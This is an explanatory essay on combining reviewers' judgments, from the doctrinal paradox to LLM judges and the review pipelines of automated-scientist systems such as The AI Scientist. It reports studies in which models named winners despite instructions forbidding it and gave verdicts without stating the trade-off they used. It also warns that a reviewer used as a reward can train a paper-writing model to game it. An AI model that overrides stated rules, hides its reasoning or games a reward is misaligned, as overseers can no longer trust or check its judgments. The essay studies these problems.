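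The legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and legal scholars call it the doctrinal paradox. In their example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a breach but no valid contract, another finds a valid contract but no breach, and the third finds both. A majority accepts each condition, but only one judge holds the defendant liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) adds an example with the same pattern as the table. Three employees would give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different condition, so all three vote no, although a majority accepts every condition.

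The paradox can also arise with scores. Suppose the conference requires at least 4 on each criterion and an average of at least 6, and each of three reviewers gives a 3 on a different criterion and 8s on the other two. All three reject the paper because each gave it a score below 4. But the average on each criterion is (3 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 6.33, which meets both requirements. A developer who uses three models as reviewers would therefore accept the paper if they averaged the scores before applying the minimum, but reject it if they applied the minimum to each model's scores first.

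When a paper has to pass every criterion, a majority vote on each criterion is never stricter than a majority vote on whether to accept. If two of the three reviewers would accept a paper, both must have passed it on every criterion, so it also wins each of the separate votes. To see how much more lenient voting by criterion is, suppose each reviewer judges each criterion correctly 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent.

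| | Voting on criteria | Voting on conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers rejected | 28% | 48% |
| Papers that fail one criterion accepted | 8.3% | 4.5% |

Voting on conclusions rejects almost half of the good papers because a reviewer who wrongly fails a paper on any one criterion votes to reject it. Voting on criteria lets the other two reviewers outvote that mistake before the verdicts are combined, though this helps less if the reviewers make the same mistakes.

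### Why a better voting rule won't help

List and Pettit prove that the conflict doesn't come from a defect of majority voting in particular. No rule for combining opinions on connected questions can satisfy four conditions at once:

- **Universal domain:** The rule works for any opinions that the members might hold, as long as each member is consistent.
- **Collective rationality:** The group has an opinion on every question, doesn't contradict itself, and accepts whatever follows from its opinions.
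- **Systematicity:** Whether the group accepts a statement depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every statement.
- **Anonymity:** All members count equally.

The problem can arise with only three reviewers and two criteria. Suppose a paper deserves acceptance if it is both valid and new. Reviewer A thinks it is both, B thinks it is only valid, and C thinks it is only new. The statements "the paper is valid" and "the paper is new" each have two supporters. "The paper deserves acceptance" has one supporter, and its denial has two. Anonymity and systematicity require the panel to treat all statements with two supporters alike.

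If two supporters are enough for the panel to adopt a claim, it holds that the paper is valid and new but doesn't deserve acceptance, which is a contradiction. If two are not enough, the panel can't hold that the paper doesn't deserve acceptance. Since it must have an opinion, it holds that the paper does deserve acceptance. That implies that the paper is valid, but the panel can't adopt that claim because it has only two supporters.

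A panel therefore has to give up one of the conditions. The lecture slides *Judgment aggregation* describe voting on criteria as giving up systematicity, because the panel votes on the criteria but derives its decision from them. Requiring a large majority for every statement gives up part of collective rationality, because it can leave the panel without an opinion. The panel can give up universal domain if the reviewers differ only in strictness. If reviewer B passes everything that reviewer A passes, and reviewer C passes everything that B passes, the majority always agrees with B and never contradicts itself. Letting an area chair overrule the reviewers gives up anonymity.

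### Voting on criteria or on conclusions

Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) reports that legal scholars have not settled whether a court should vote on the conclusion or on the separate issues. Voting on the conclusion respects the judges' final views, while voting on the issues gives the court a rationale for its decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* points out that judges can't clear a defendant while declaring that both conditions for liability hold. A conference that rejected the paper in the table would likewise have to explain to its authors why it did so when separate majorities of reviewers found the paper valid, new and rigorous.

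The better procedure depends on why the reviewers disagree. If all three considered the same evidence and one judged it more harshly, the other two probably correct for that, which favors voting on criteria. But A may have found leaked test data, B an earlier paper with the same result, and C a missing baseline. All three objections could then be correct, yet each would lose two to one in a vote on criteria. This pattern is easy to detect, so a committee can ask every reviewer to look at the other two objections before either kind of vote.

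### Mean, median and the lone dissenter

Suppose only one reviewer notices the leak in the running example and gives the paper a 3 overall, while the other two give it an 8. The mean is 6.33 and the median is 8, so both accept the paper at a cutoff of 6. The median would stay at 8 however low the dissenter's score was, which is the kind of insensitivity Barceló and colleagues object to. Under the mean, the dissenter could get the paper rejected by giving it a 1, or by giving it a 3 if the other two had given it a 7. Whether the dissenter's objection leads to rejection under the mean depends on how highly the other reviewers score the paper, even if they never looked for a leak.

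A lone dissenter has even less influence on a larger panel. With five reviewers, four scores of 8 and one of 1 average 6.6, so even the lowest possible score can't prevent acceptance.

When only one reviewer objects, the others may have said nothing because the problem doesn't exist, so it isn't obvious that the objection should prevail. Suppose 20% of papers have a fatal flaw, each reviewer notices it 40% of the time, and each reviewer reports a nonexistent flaw in 5% of sound papers. If three reviewers work independently, exactly one of them will object to 43% of the flawed papers and 14% of the sound ones. About 44% of lone objections are then correct, which is far too many to let the majority overrule them but too few to justify automatic rejection. A majority vote would catch 35% of the flawed papers, while checking every objection would catch up to 78%.

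The choice between mean and median often affects the scores of AI panels. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models advise legal clients, with three other models as judges. When all three could judge, the final score was the median of their scores. Using the mean instead would have moved 51% of the scores for handling of legal issues by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If two judges answer yes to a yes-or-no question and one answers no, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67.

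Zhang and colleagues prefer the median because it follows the two judges who agree, so one unusually strict or lenient judge can't change the score. On 422 questions that legal experts also answered, the panel matched the experts' majority answer 95.5% of the time. But most of those questions were about whether something appears in a transcript or memo that every judge has read, so a lone dissenter has probably misread it. By contrast, two reviewers can easily miss a subtle error in a proof.

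### A model that decides without a stated rule

Many developers replace the vote with a model that reads the scores or reviews and makes the decision. The AI Scientist, for example, uses a model in the role of area chair. If the instructions don't specify how to weigh the criteria, the model has to use its own rule. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to test how models decide in this situation.

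The benchmark contains pairs of answers to simple problems, such as which of two numbers is larger. Each answer passes or fails each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. In 2,566 of the 4,200 pairs, one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In another 289, the answers do equally well on every criterion. In the remaining 1,345, each answer is better on something, so the winner depends on how much each criterion counts.

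In the main test, Pan and colleagues gave models the correct result for every criterion, so the models had nothing to score. The researchers instructed the models to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to report every conflict as undecided. They also explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority voting. Six open-weight models, run without step-by-step reasoning, correctly handled every pair that had no conflict, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts.

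Pan and colleagues then repeated the test with the two answers in the opposite order.

| Model | Conflicts with an unsupported winner, original order | Same answer won in both orders | Same position won in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% | 0% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% | 0% |
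| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |

For every model except EXAONE and Phi, most of the unsupported winners depended on the order of the answers. GLM usually chose whichever came first. Across the six models, the same answer won in both orders 577 times, and it was always the one that did better on more criteria, as under the majority rule that the instructions had banned.

Accepting any paper that passes most of the criteria would be a bad rule. The paper with the suspected leak scores well for novelty and rigor but badly for validity, so it would be accepted by two criteria to one.

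Reasoning almost eliminated the errors. Pan and colleagues tested three models, including two of the original six, on every possible pattern of results in several formats. With reasoning turned off, the models named an unsupported winner in 21% of their judgments of conflicts, compared with two of 9,720 when it was turned on. One of those two errors came from a missed entry, and in the other the model wrote that the criteria conflicted four to one but still chose the answer favored by the four.

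A capable model can follow a rule for combining verdicts, but it needs to be given one. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the text of the answers and had it judge the criteria itself. They tested 200 conflicts, each in both orders. With the rule in the instructions, the model named no winner in any of the 400 cases. When they asked for an overall assessment and left the trade-off open, it named a winner in 176 cases (44%).

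In 119 of those cases, or 29.8% of all 400, the model never stated how it had traded one criterion against another. In 52 of them, it gave only the criterion results and a verdict. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion. The model named a winner much more often when the count was lopsided. It did so in 5% of cases when each answer was better on one criterion, 66% when the count was two to one, and 96% when it was four to one. Whenever it named a winner in an uneven conflict, it chose the answer that was ahead on the count.

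Choosing a winner isn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody had told the model to leave conflicts undecided. But readers can't tell which rule the model used, so they can't object to it. Some of the difference between the two versions may come from the output format, because the model could give an explanation only when the trade-off was open.

A clear rule can't correct the scores that go into it. Pan and colleagues also used 23 pairs of longer answers. For each pair, four people had agreed which answer was more helpful, which was more truthful and which was less harmful, and these criteria conflicted. Even with the rule in its instructions, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 responses. It never broke the rule, but in those 16 its own scores for the criteria differed from the people's and showed no conflict.

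People disagree about criterion scores too. Pan and colleagues applied the same rule to each person's own ratings of the criteria and compared the answer it favored with that person's overall preference. The two conflicted in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they replaced each person's ratings with the average of three other people's, this rose to 28.8%. In these comparisons, one answer was at least as good as the other on every criterion, so the increase came from disagreement about how well the answers met each criterion, not from difficulty in combining the criteria.

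### Deciding only when every permitted weighting agrees

Pan and colleagues propose that whoever writes the criteria should also state a range of acceptable weights. Let xₖ be answer A's score minus answer B's score on criterion k, and let W be the set of permitted weightings. The evaluator calculates the lowest and highest possible value of

Σ wₖxₖ

over all the weightings in W. If even the lowest value is positive, A wins under every permitted weighting. If even the highest is negative, B wins. Otherwise the evaluator withholds a verdict.

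A committee can apply the same rule to a single paper by comparing its total with the cutoff. Suppose the committee allows each criterion a weight between 0.2 and 0.5. The running example scored 3 for validity, 9 for novelty and 8 for rigor. Its lowest total is 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.7, and its highest is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.5. The cutoff of 6 lies between them, so the rule gives no decision. If the committee limited validity's weight to 0.4, the lowest total would be 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2, and the rule would accept the paper. Narrowing the range is a value judgment that the committee has to make openly instead of leaving it to the model.

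The rule leaves some cases for people to decide. In 30,425 comparisons of AI conversations that people rated on four criteria, requiring the winner to be no worse on any criterion produced a verdict 78.0% of the time. Limiting each weight to between 0.2 and 0.4 raised this to 80.5%. The verdict conflicted with the person's overall choice in 3.9% of the newly decided comparisons, compared with 0.9% of those already decided, so cases that depend on the weights are harder to get right.

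Pan and colleagues note that the method assumes a weighted sum and needs a separate rule for vetoes. In the running example, every permitted weighting could favor acceptance even if the leak turned out to be real.

### Can a model work out the rule?

A model might be able to infer the right rule from past decisions, but this is hard to test on real papers because nobody knows how likely a particular paper was to be accepted. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by simulating a conference with a known rule. Each simulated paper has eight qualities, graded 0, 1 or 2, and their weights depend on whether the paper is theoretical, empirical or applied. A paper is accepted if its weighted score, plus a random adjustment for variation between committees, is at least 11.5. A serious validity flaw leads to rejection whatever the score.

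The model reads a short memo describing the paper. One of the published memos describes a theoretical paper, which scores as follows.

| Quality | Description in the memo | Grade | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Modest changes to existing techniques | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Significance | Narrow interest | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Validity | Sound | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Evidence | 3.8 out of 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
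| Comparisons | Partly developed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Robustness | Holds under some changes in assumptions | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Reproducibility | Partial | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clarity | 3.9 out of 5 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| **Total** | | | | **12.0** |

The random adjustment is a whole number, so the paper gets in unless the adjustment is negative. That gives it an 86% chance of acceptance despite the lowest grades for novelty and significance. A limited concern about validity would make its score 10 and reduce its chance to 5%, and a serious flaw would leave it with no chance.

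In the main comparison, the memos left out novelty, so the models had to account for not knowing it. Dai and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each model's probabilities were from the true ones. It is 0 if every probability is right and grows as they get worse. They gave two models, Jev (which also checks premises in PremiseCheck) and GPT-5.6 Luna (a cheap OpenAI model), varying numbers of example papers with known decisions. Ignoring the memo and always answering 24.1%, the overall acceptance rate, would score about 0.36.

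| | No examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.248 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.199 | 0.411 |

Jev improved with examples, while Luna got worse and did less well than the constant answer. Even the two best results in the table have more than half the constant answer's error. Larger models may do better. When Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 examples each, GPT-5.6 Terra, which costs ten times as much as Luna, came closest to the true probabilities in peer review.

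These averages don't show whether the models had learned the veto, but a veto is hard to learn from so few decisions. About 15% of the simulated papers have a serious flaw, so 50 examples include seven or eight flawed papers on average, all rejected. Since the conference rejects 76% of papers, there is an 11% chance that eight ordinary papers would all be rejected too. A committee that wants a model to apply a veto should state it in the instructions.

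### Formulas against expert judgment

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. The rules did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues analyzed 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%.

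The experts' experience and the type of judgment made little difference. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while people's answers vary. A language model's answers may vary too, as the effects of answer order in TradeoffBench show.

These studies compare ways of combining information once it has been collected, so an expert may still be the best source for each criterion score even if a formula combines the scores better. The outcomes were also usually measurable, as they were for Dawes, while a paper's worth is not.

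### Reasons that fit no criterion

Meehl also described the best case for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs and no formula can include every rare fact that might matter.

A fixed sum over validity, novelty and rigor would miss unusual facts that could change the decision. An area chair may learn that the authors copied their text, that the dataset contains private medical records, or that a harsh reviewer confused the paper with another one. A paper may also matter for a reason the form doesn't cover, such as settling a dispute that has held up a whole subfield.

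People tend to overrule formulas too often. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded that experts who could overrule a formula made more wrong corrections than right ones. An area chair, human or AI, should therefore have to state the fact that justifies departing from the formula, so that someone else can check it. "The paper contains copied text" meets this standard, but "the paper feels incremental" does not, because the formula already counts novelty.

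### How closely decisions follow the ratings

At ICLR, area chairs may go against the average rating, but they rarely do. Wen (2026), in *Decoupling Scores and Text*, tried to predict the decisions on ICLR 2025 submissions from their reviews. Accepting every paper with an average rating above 5.8 matched 90.65% of the decisions. The best statistical model, trained on the ratings from 2022 to 2024, matched 91.00%. Always predicting rejection would have matched about 68%.

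| Information used | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings, statistical model | 91% |
| Ratings, average above 5.8 | 91% |
| Ratings, language model | 86% |
| Review text only | 81% |
| Ratings and review text | 87% |

Language models that saw only the ratings did worse than the simple cutoff, with accuracies from 76% to 86%. This looks like Meehl's result again, although the models had no training on ICLR decisions and didn't know the cutoff. They were also older models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All their accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests that Wen tested them on a small sample, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

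Review text was a worse guide than ratings, and no model that read both did as well as the cutoff alone. Wen attributes this to politeness. Even in reviews of rejected papers, positive words outnumbered negative ones, so a model could easily misclassify a courteous rejection as support. An area-chair model that reads only the text of human reviews is therefore likely to be too lenient. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the gap, because reviewers can change their ratings after rebuttal, while some of the text came only from the initial reviews.

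The high accuracy also includes many easy cases. Wen counted papers withdrawn after review as rejections, and these often have low ratings. Accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, on papers with conflicting ratings near the cutoff, where an area chair's judgment matters most.

Wen looked for signs that one strong objection can get a paper rejected. The hard cases, rejected papers that looked acceptable with an average rating of 5.63, tended to have negatively skewed ratings, meaning that most were fairly high and a few were lower. Wen interprets this as a veto by a single reviewer. But three ratings of 6 and one of 5 are also negatively skewed, and a 5 is hardly a strong objection. A more direct test would compare papers that have the same average rating, with and without one very low rating.

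### Scoring first, judging last

In 2019, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony published the mediating assessments protocol, which keeps judgment but aims to limit its errors. It is meant for large decisions, such as whether to buy a company. The decision-makers first agree on a short list of questions that the decision depends on. They then answer each question from its own evidence, as independently of the other answers as possible. They discuss the decision as a whole only after answering every question, and they may then use their intuition without being bound by a formula.

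The idea goes back to Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers' general impressions of recruits had predicted little, so Kahneman had them rate six traits one at a time, using factual questions about each recruit's past. The interviewers complained that this turned them into robots, so he let them add an overall intuitive score at the end. The sum of the six ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had, and the intuitive score did about as well as the sum. The army gave the two equal weight in its final grade.

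This suggests that intuition can help once people have examined the facts separately. The evidence for the full protocol is weaker, because it comes mostly from research on interviews, where each candidate's later performance shows whether the judgment was good.

If a committee applied the protocol to the paper with the suspected leak, the validity helper would check for the leak without knowing that another helper had given the paper a 9 for novelty, since an exciting result might make it more lenient. The final judge would then see all three scores, the evidence for each, and the result of the agreed formula, and would explain any departure from that result.

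It is harder to ensure that the scores come before the decision when one model does everything. If it gives all the scores and the decision in one response, an early impression of the paper can influence every score, just as a human reviewer may choose the overall rating first and fill in the rest to match. Using a separate call for each question, with only the relevant evidence, at least prevents one criterion's score from influencing the next.

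## How automated-scientist systems decide

An automated scientist has to decide which ideas to test, which experiments to continue and whether the finished paper is good. The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI developed with university researchers, is one of the best-documented systems of this kind. Its developers have compared its reviewer's decisions with those of real conferences and submitted its papers to human reviewers.

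### Decisions before the review

The version of The AI Scientist that starts from human-written code first proposes research ideas and rates each one from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. A model then searches the academic database Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds and discards any idea that is too close to existing work, whatever its ratings. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, report that the code also discards an idea if the model reaches no decision after ten rounds.

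The strictness of this filter depends on the model. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) had four models each propose about 50 ideas for improving image-generation methods. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49 of 51 ideas passed, but with Llama 3.1 405B only 31 of 51 did. Each model judged its own ideas, so the difference doesn't show which model was more original.

A newer version writes its code from scratch. It searches the literature while it develops an idea, but Liu and colleagues found that it gives no separate verdict on novelty, and a person picks the idea to pursue. The final reviewer doesn't search the literature, so if the early search misses a paper with the same result, the reviewer can notice the overlap only if the underlying model retained that paper from training.

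The newer version then tries many variants of the experiment. The system marks a variant as buggy if its code crashes or if a model that examines the plots finds a problem such as a missing legend. At the end of each of four stages, another model picks the most promising variant as the starting point for the next stage.

### From paper to verdict

The Automated Reviewer reads the text of the finished paper, but not its figures, code or experiment logs. Its prompt includes the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. The model lists strengths and weaknesses and scores soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4. It also gives an overall score from 1 to 10, a confidence level, and a decision to accept or reject the paper.

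The same model writes five such reviews independently, using the same prompt. It then reads all five in the role of area chair and writes a combined review with the final decision. In their published instructions, Lu and colleagues tell it to be "critical and cautious", to find consensus and to respect all the reviewers' opinions, but they set no weights and no minimum score for soundness. If only one of the five reviews mentions a fatal flaw, the model has to choose between rejecting the paper out of caution and accepting it to follow the consensus.

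One of the published reviews from 2024 shows that the decision can differ from what the scores suggest. The AI Scientist had written a paper on image-generation methods. The reviewer gave it 3 out of 4 each for soundness, presentation and contribution, and 5 out of 10 overall, which means "borderline accept" on the NeurIPS scale. But it rejected the paper, objecting to the simple datasets, heavy computing requirements and lack of theoretical justification.

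When Lu and colleagues read the paper themselves, they found more basic problems. The code used only two of the values that an "upscaling" layer produced, so the layer didn't really upscale anything. The reviewer had asked for more detail about the upscaling but had not identified this error. The paper also described a result as an improvement when it had become 3.3% worse.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

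The developers published a new version of the reviewer in *Nature* in March 2026.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
| Reviews per paper | 5 | 5 |
| Rounds of self-revision | 5 | None |
| Human reviews in the prompt as examples | 1 | None |
| Rule for accepting | Overall score of at least 6 | The area-chair model decides |
| Test papers | 500 from ICLR 2022 | 1,000 from ICLR 2017–2024, and a separate 2025 set |
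| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 69%; 66% on the 2025 papers |
| False acceptance rate | 31% | 45%; 52% on the 2025 papers |
| False rejection rate | 39% | 17%; 17% on the 2025 papers |

In 2024 the developers replaced the model's own decisions with a score cutoff because GPT-4o was far too strict, rejecting 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Accepting every paper with a score of 6 or more reduced that share to 39% but raised the false acceptance rate from 4% to 31%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too lenient. It accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, so the developers had to raise its cutoff to 8. Both models had the same guidelines, so a cutoff that suits one model may be badly wrong for another.

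Lu and colleagues also argued in 2024 that their AI reviewer agreed with human reviewers more than human reviewers agreed with each other. Its scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score for a paper, while the scores of two human reviewers had a correlation of 0.14. This comparison favors the AI reviewer because an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score. If any two human reviewers have a correlation of 0.14, another human reviewer should have a correlation of about 0.21 with the average of three others, or 0.23 with the average of four.

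For the 2026 version, Lu and colleagues tested several designs and chose five reviews plus an area chair because that design improved every measure. Balanced accuracy rose from 72% with a single review to 77% with five, but was 66% with three. Each figure has a margin of error of 10 points or more, so the test was too small to show that five reviews help. The chosen design scored 69% in the main evaluation on papers from the same years.

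### The comparison with human committees

The table gives the full results. The human column is the benchmark from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, and the years are those of the test papers. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are correct with the share of deserving papers it accepts, and is high only if both are high.

| Measure | Human committee | Random decisions, 2017–2024 | Always reject, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Random decisions, 2025 | Always reject, 2025 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
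|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.66 ± 0.03 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.63 ± 0.09 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.67 ± 0.09 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.69 ± 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.65 ± 0.10 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.52 ± 0.10 |
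| False rejection rate | 0.52 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.17 ± 0.07 |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test, because the model could have seen the earlier decisions in its training data. But the test may still have been slightly too easy, because the accepted papers were final versions and the rejected ones were original submissions, as in Jin's study.

The automated reviewer matches the human committee on balanced accuracy and has a clearly higher F1, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two sets of test papers could explain the higher F1. F1 depends on how many of the test papers deserve acceptance. ICLR had accepted 44% of the 2025 papers used to test the reviewer, while the first committee in the human experiment had accepted only 27%. Accepting every paper would score 0.61 on the 2025 set, well above the human 0.49. If only 27% of those papers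 had been accepted and the reviewer's error rates had stayed the same, its F1 would have been about 0.51.

On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer and the human committee had the same balanced accuracy but made the two kinds of error at very different rates. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected and rejected 17% of the papers it should have accepted. The committee's rates were the reverse, at 17% and 52%. Balanced accuracy gives the two rates equal weight, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

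It makes a big difference to a conference that rejects most submissions. ICLR, for example, accepted 32% of submissions in 2025. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and 320 of them deserve acceptance.

| | Automated Reviewer | Human committee |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving papers accepted | 266 | 154 |
| Undeserving papers accepted | 354 | 116 |
| Share of acceptances that are correct | 43% | 57% |
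| Share of rejections that are correct | 86% | 77% |

This calculation assumes the conference's decisions define which papers deserve acceptance and both sets of error rates would stay the same for these papers. Under these assumptions, an acceptance from the Automated Reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right. It would also accept about 620 papers, almost twice as many as the conference has room for. Its rejections are more reliable than the committee's, so it would work better as a first filter than for making final decisions.

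Adding one instruction can reduce a reviewer's false acceptances but increase its false rejections. When Lu and colleagues told a single o4-mini reviewer to reject papers when uncertain, its false acceptance rate fell from 45% to 18% and its false rejection rate rose from 15% to 41%. Balanced accuracy rose only from 72% to 73%, and the developers saw no meaningful improvement. But if 32% of the papers should be accepted, the share of acceptances that are correct would rise from 47% to 61%.

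### The workshop test

In 2025, with the organizers' agreement, the developers submitted three AI-written papers to an ICLR workshop on deep learning methods that had not worked as hoped. Reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it.

The organizers said that in all likelihood they would have accepted the paper. But the team withdrew it as planned, so the organizers never carried out the final step, in which they could still have rejected it, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team's researchers judged one of the three papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough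 for the main conference.

People also chose which papers to submit. For each paper, they selected one idea, one experimental attempt and one draft. The table shows how many of each they had to choose from.

| Paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization (the successful paper) | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | 25, shared with the previous paper | 6 | 7 |
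| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The selectors checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and tested the idea correctly, and whether the draft was complete and properly formatted. Lu and colleagues argue that the system would have written the same three papers without this selection, only at greater cost. They are right about the writing, but a system that produces 37 drafts must also identify the good ones, and the test doesn't show that it can.

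The Automated Reviewer, using its usual prompt, rated all three submissions below the standard for a conference. After the developers adapted the prompt to a workshop, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had favored. This match is encouraging, but picking one of the three at random would have produced it a third of the time.

The successful paper had a flaw much like the one in the running example. It reported that a training penalty failed to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways. When the developers examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data, which made the test a poor measure of how the networks handle new examples. The workshop reviewers instead mainly criticized the weak motivation and the narrow range of experiments.

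The developers also thought the paper's wording could mislead readers about which part of the network the penalty applied to, and the reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made that mistake. The paper persuaded its reviewers, but their scores are weak evidence that its central claim was valid.

### Using the reviewer to measure progress

Lu and colleagues also use the Automated Reviewer to track whether the AI Scientist is improving. They generated papers with models released at different times and found that papers from newer models received higher scores. A straight line fitted to the results explains about half of the variation in scores. Sakana AI calls this trend a "clear scaling law".

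Scores also rose when the system had more computing power for experiments. Each point on that graph represents 30 scores, but these come from five reviews of each of only six papers, which develop three ideas. Five reviews of the same paper provide less information than reviews of five different papers, so the published margins of error are probably too small.

A larger problem is that the developers validated the reviewer almost entirely on papers by people. Newer models may write more convincingly without doing sounder research, and a reviewer that reads only the text could easily mistake better writing for better research. *ScientistOne* (2026), which presents a competing system, used a different AI reviewer with access to the literature to grade 15 papers by the newer version of the AI Scientist. The papers averaged 3.1 out of 4 for clarity but only 1.5 for soundness, and the reviewer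 accepted none of them. It accepted 6 of 15 papers by ScientistOne. ScientistOne's developers have an interest in this result, but the gap between clarity and soundness is consistent with the concern that AI systems write better than they do research.

Scores from different versions of a reviewer aren't comparable either. In the 2024 results, the image-generation papers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 3.82, and the best scored 6. In the 2026 results, apparently for the same papers, the average was 2.97 and the top score was 4. The 2024 paper reported that the AI Scientist's papers could exceed the acceptance threshold of a top conference, as judged by the system's own reviewer, but none of the 2026 scores for the same models and topics is above 5.

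Using the same version of the reviewer throughout the comparison avoids this problem, and the upward trend may well be real. Independent human reviews of a sample of papers from each model would test the trend better.

### Reviews as rewards, panels and filters

CycleResearcher also writes whole papers. According to Liu and colleagues, a reviewer model trained on ICLR reviews grades each finished paper, and the grade serves as a reward for training the model that writes the papers. The reviewer gives ratings and a decision but no separate score for novelty. If it grades a bad paper too highly, it can let that paper through and also train the writing model to repeat whatever earned the grade. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) warns that rewards of this kind favor papers that suit the reviewer and can crowd out exploration.

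Some venues use several AI reviewers. *MLReplicate* (2026) submitted 37 papers to a 2025 conference for AI-written research. The papers were by systems including CycleResearcher and both versions of the AI Scientist. Three reviewing systems, including DeepReviewer, separately scored each paper on six criteria, gave an overall recommendation and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether it contained made-up content. Average overall ratings ranged from borderline reject to reject. The organizers of Agents4Science 2025, another conference for papers written mainly by AI, had AI systems review the submissions first and human experts assess the most promising ones, which suits AI reviewers whose rejections are more reliable than their acceptances.

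Systems also differ in what happens when an idea fails a novelty check. The table draws on the survey by Liu and colleagues.

| System | Effect of a poor novelty verdict |
|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | The system discards the idea |
| CoI-Agent | The system sees the similar paper and writes a new idea |
| DeepScientist, public code | A score below 7 stops the idea from advancing |
| Robin | The idea drops in a ranking, from which people choose |
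| AutoResearchClaw | A person receives a recommendation to proceed, change the idea or stop |

In the AI Scientist and DeepScientist, one mistaken verdict can eliminate a good idea. CoI-Agent's method seems better when a verdict is doubtful, because the system can revise the idea in response to a specific earlier paper.

Another system, described in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), changes its criteria to fit the task. At the start of each project, a model writes new instructions for the reviewer. These may stress rigor for a study of disease and novelty for a search for new mechanisms. This avoids judging every project by the same standard, but it leaves the weight of each criterion up to a model. The system saves the instructions so that people can check them later. It also turns the reviewer off while it explores a dataset freely.

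### Systems with explicit gates

Several systems from 2026 replace some of the overall judgment with gates, which are written conditions that a claim must meet before it can go into the paper. In *ResearchLoop* (2026), each gate lists the files needed to support a certain type of claim, where they must be, and how to inspect them. The system may check that a file exists, has certain content or is unaltered. The gate also states whether a claim must pass all the checks or just one. If two gates give different results for a claim, the stricter one applies by default. Any gate can therefore block a claim, so sound claims are more likely to be wrongly blocked as gates are added.

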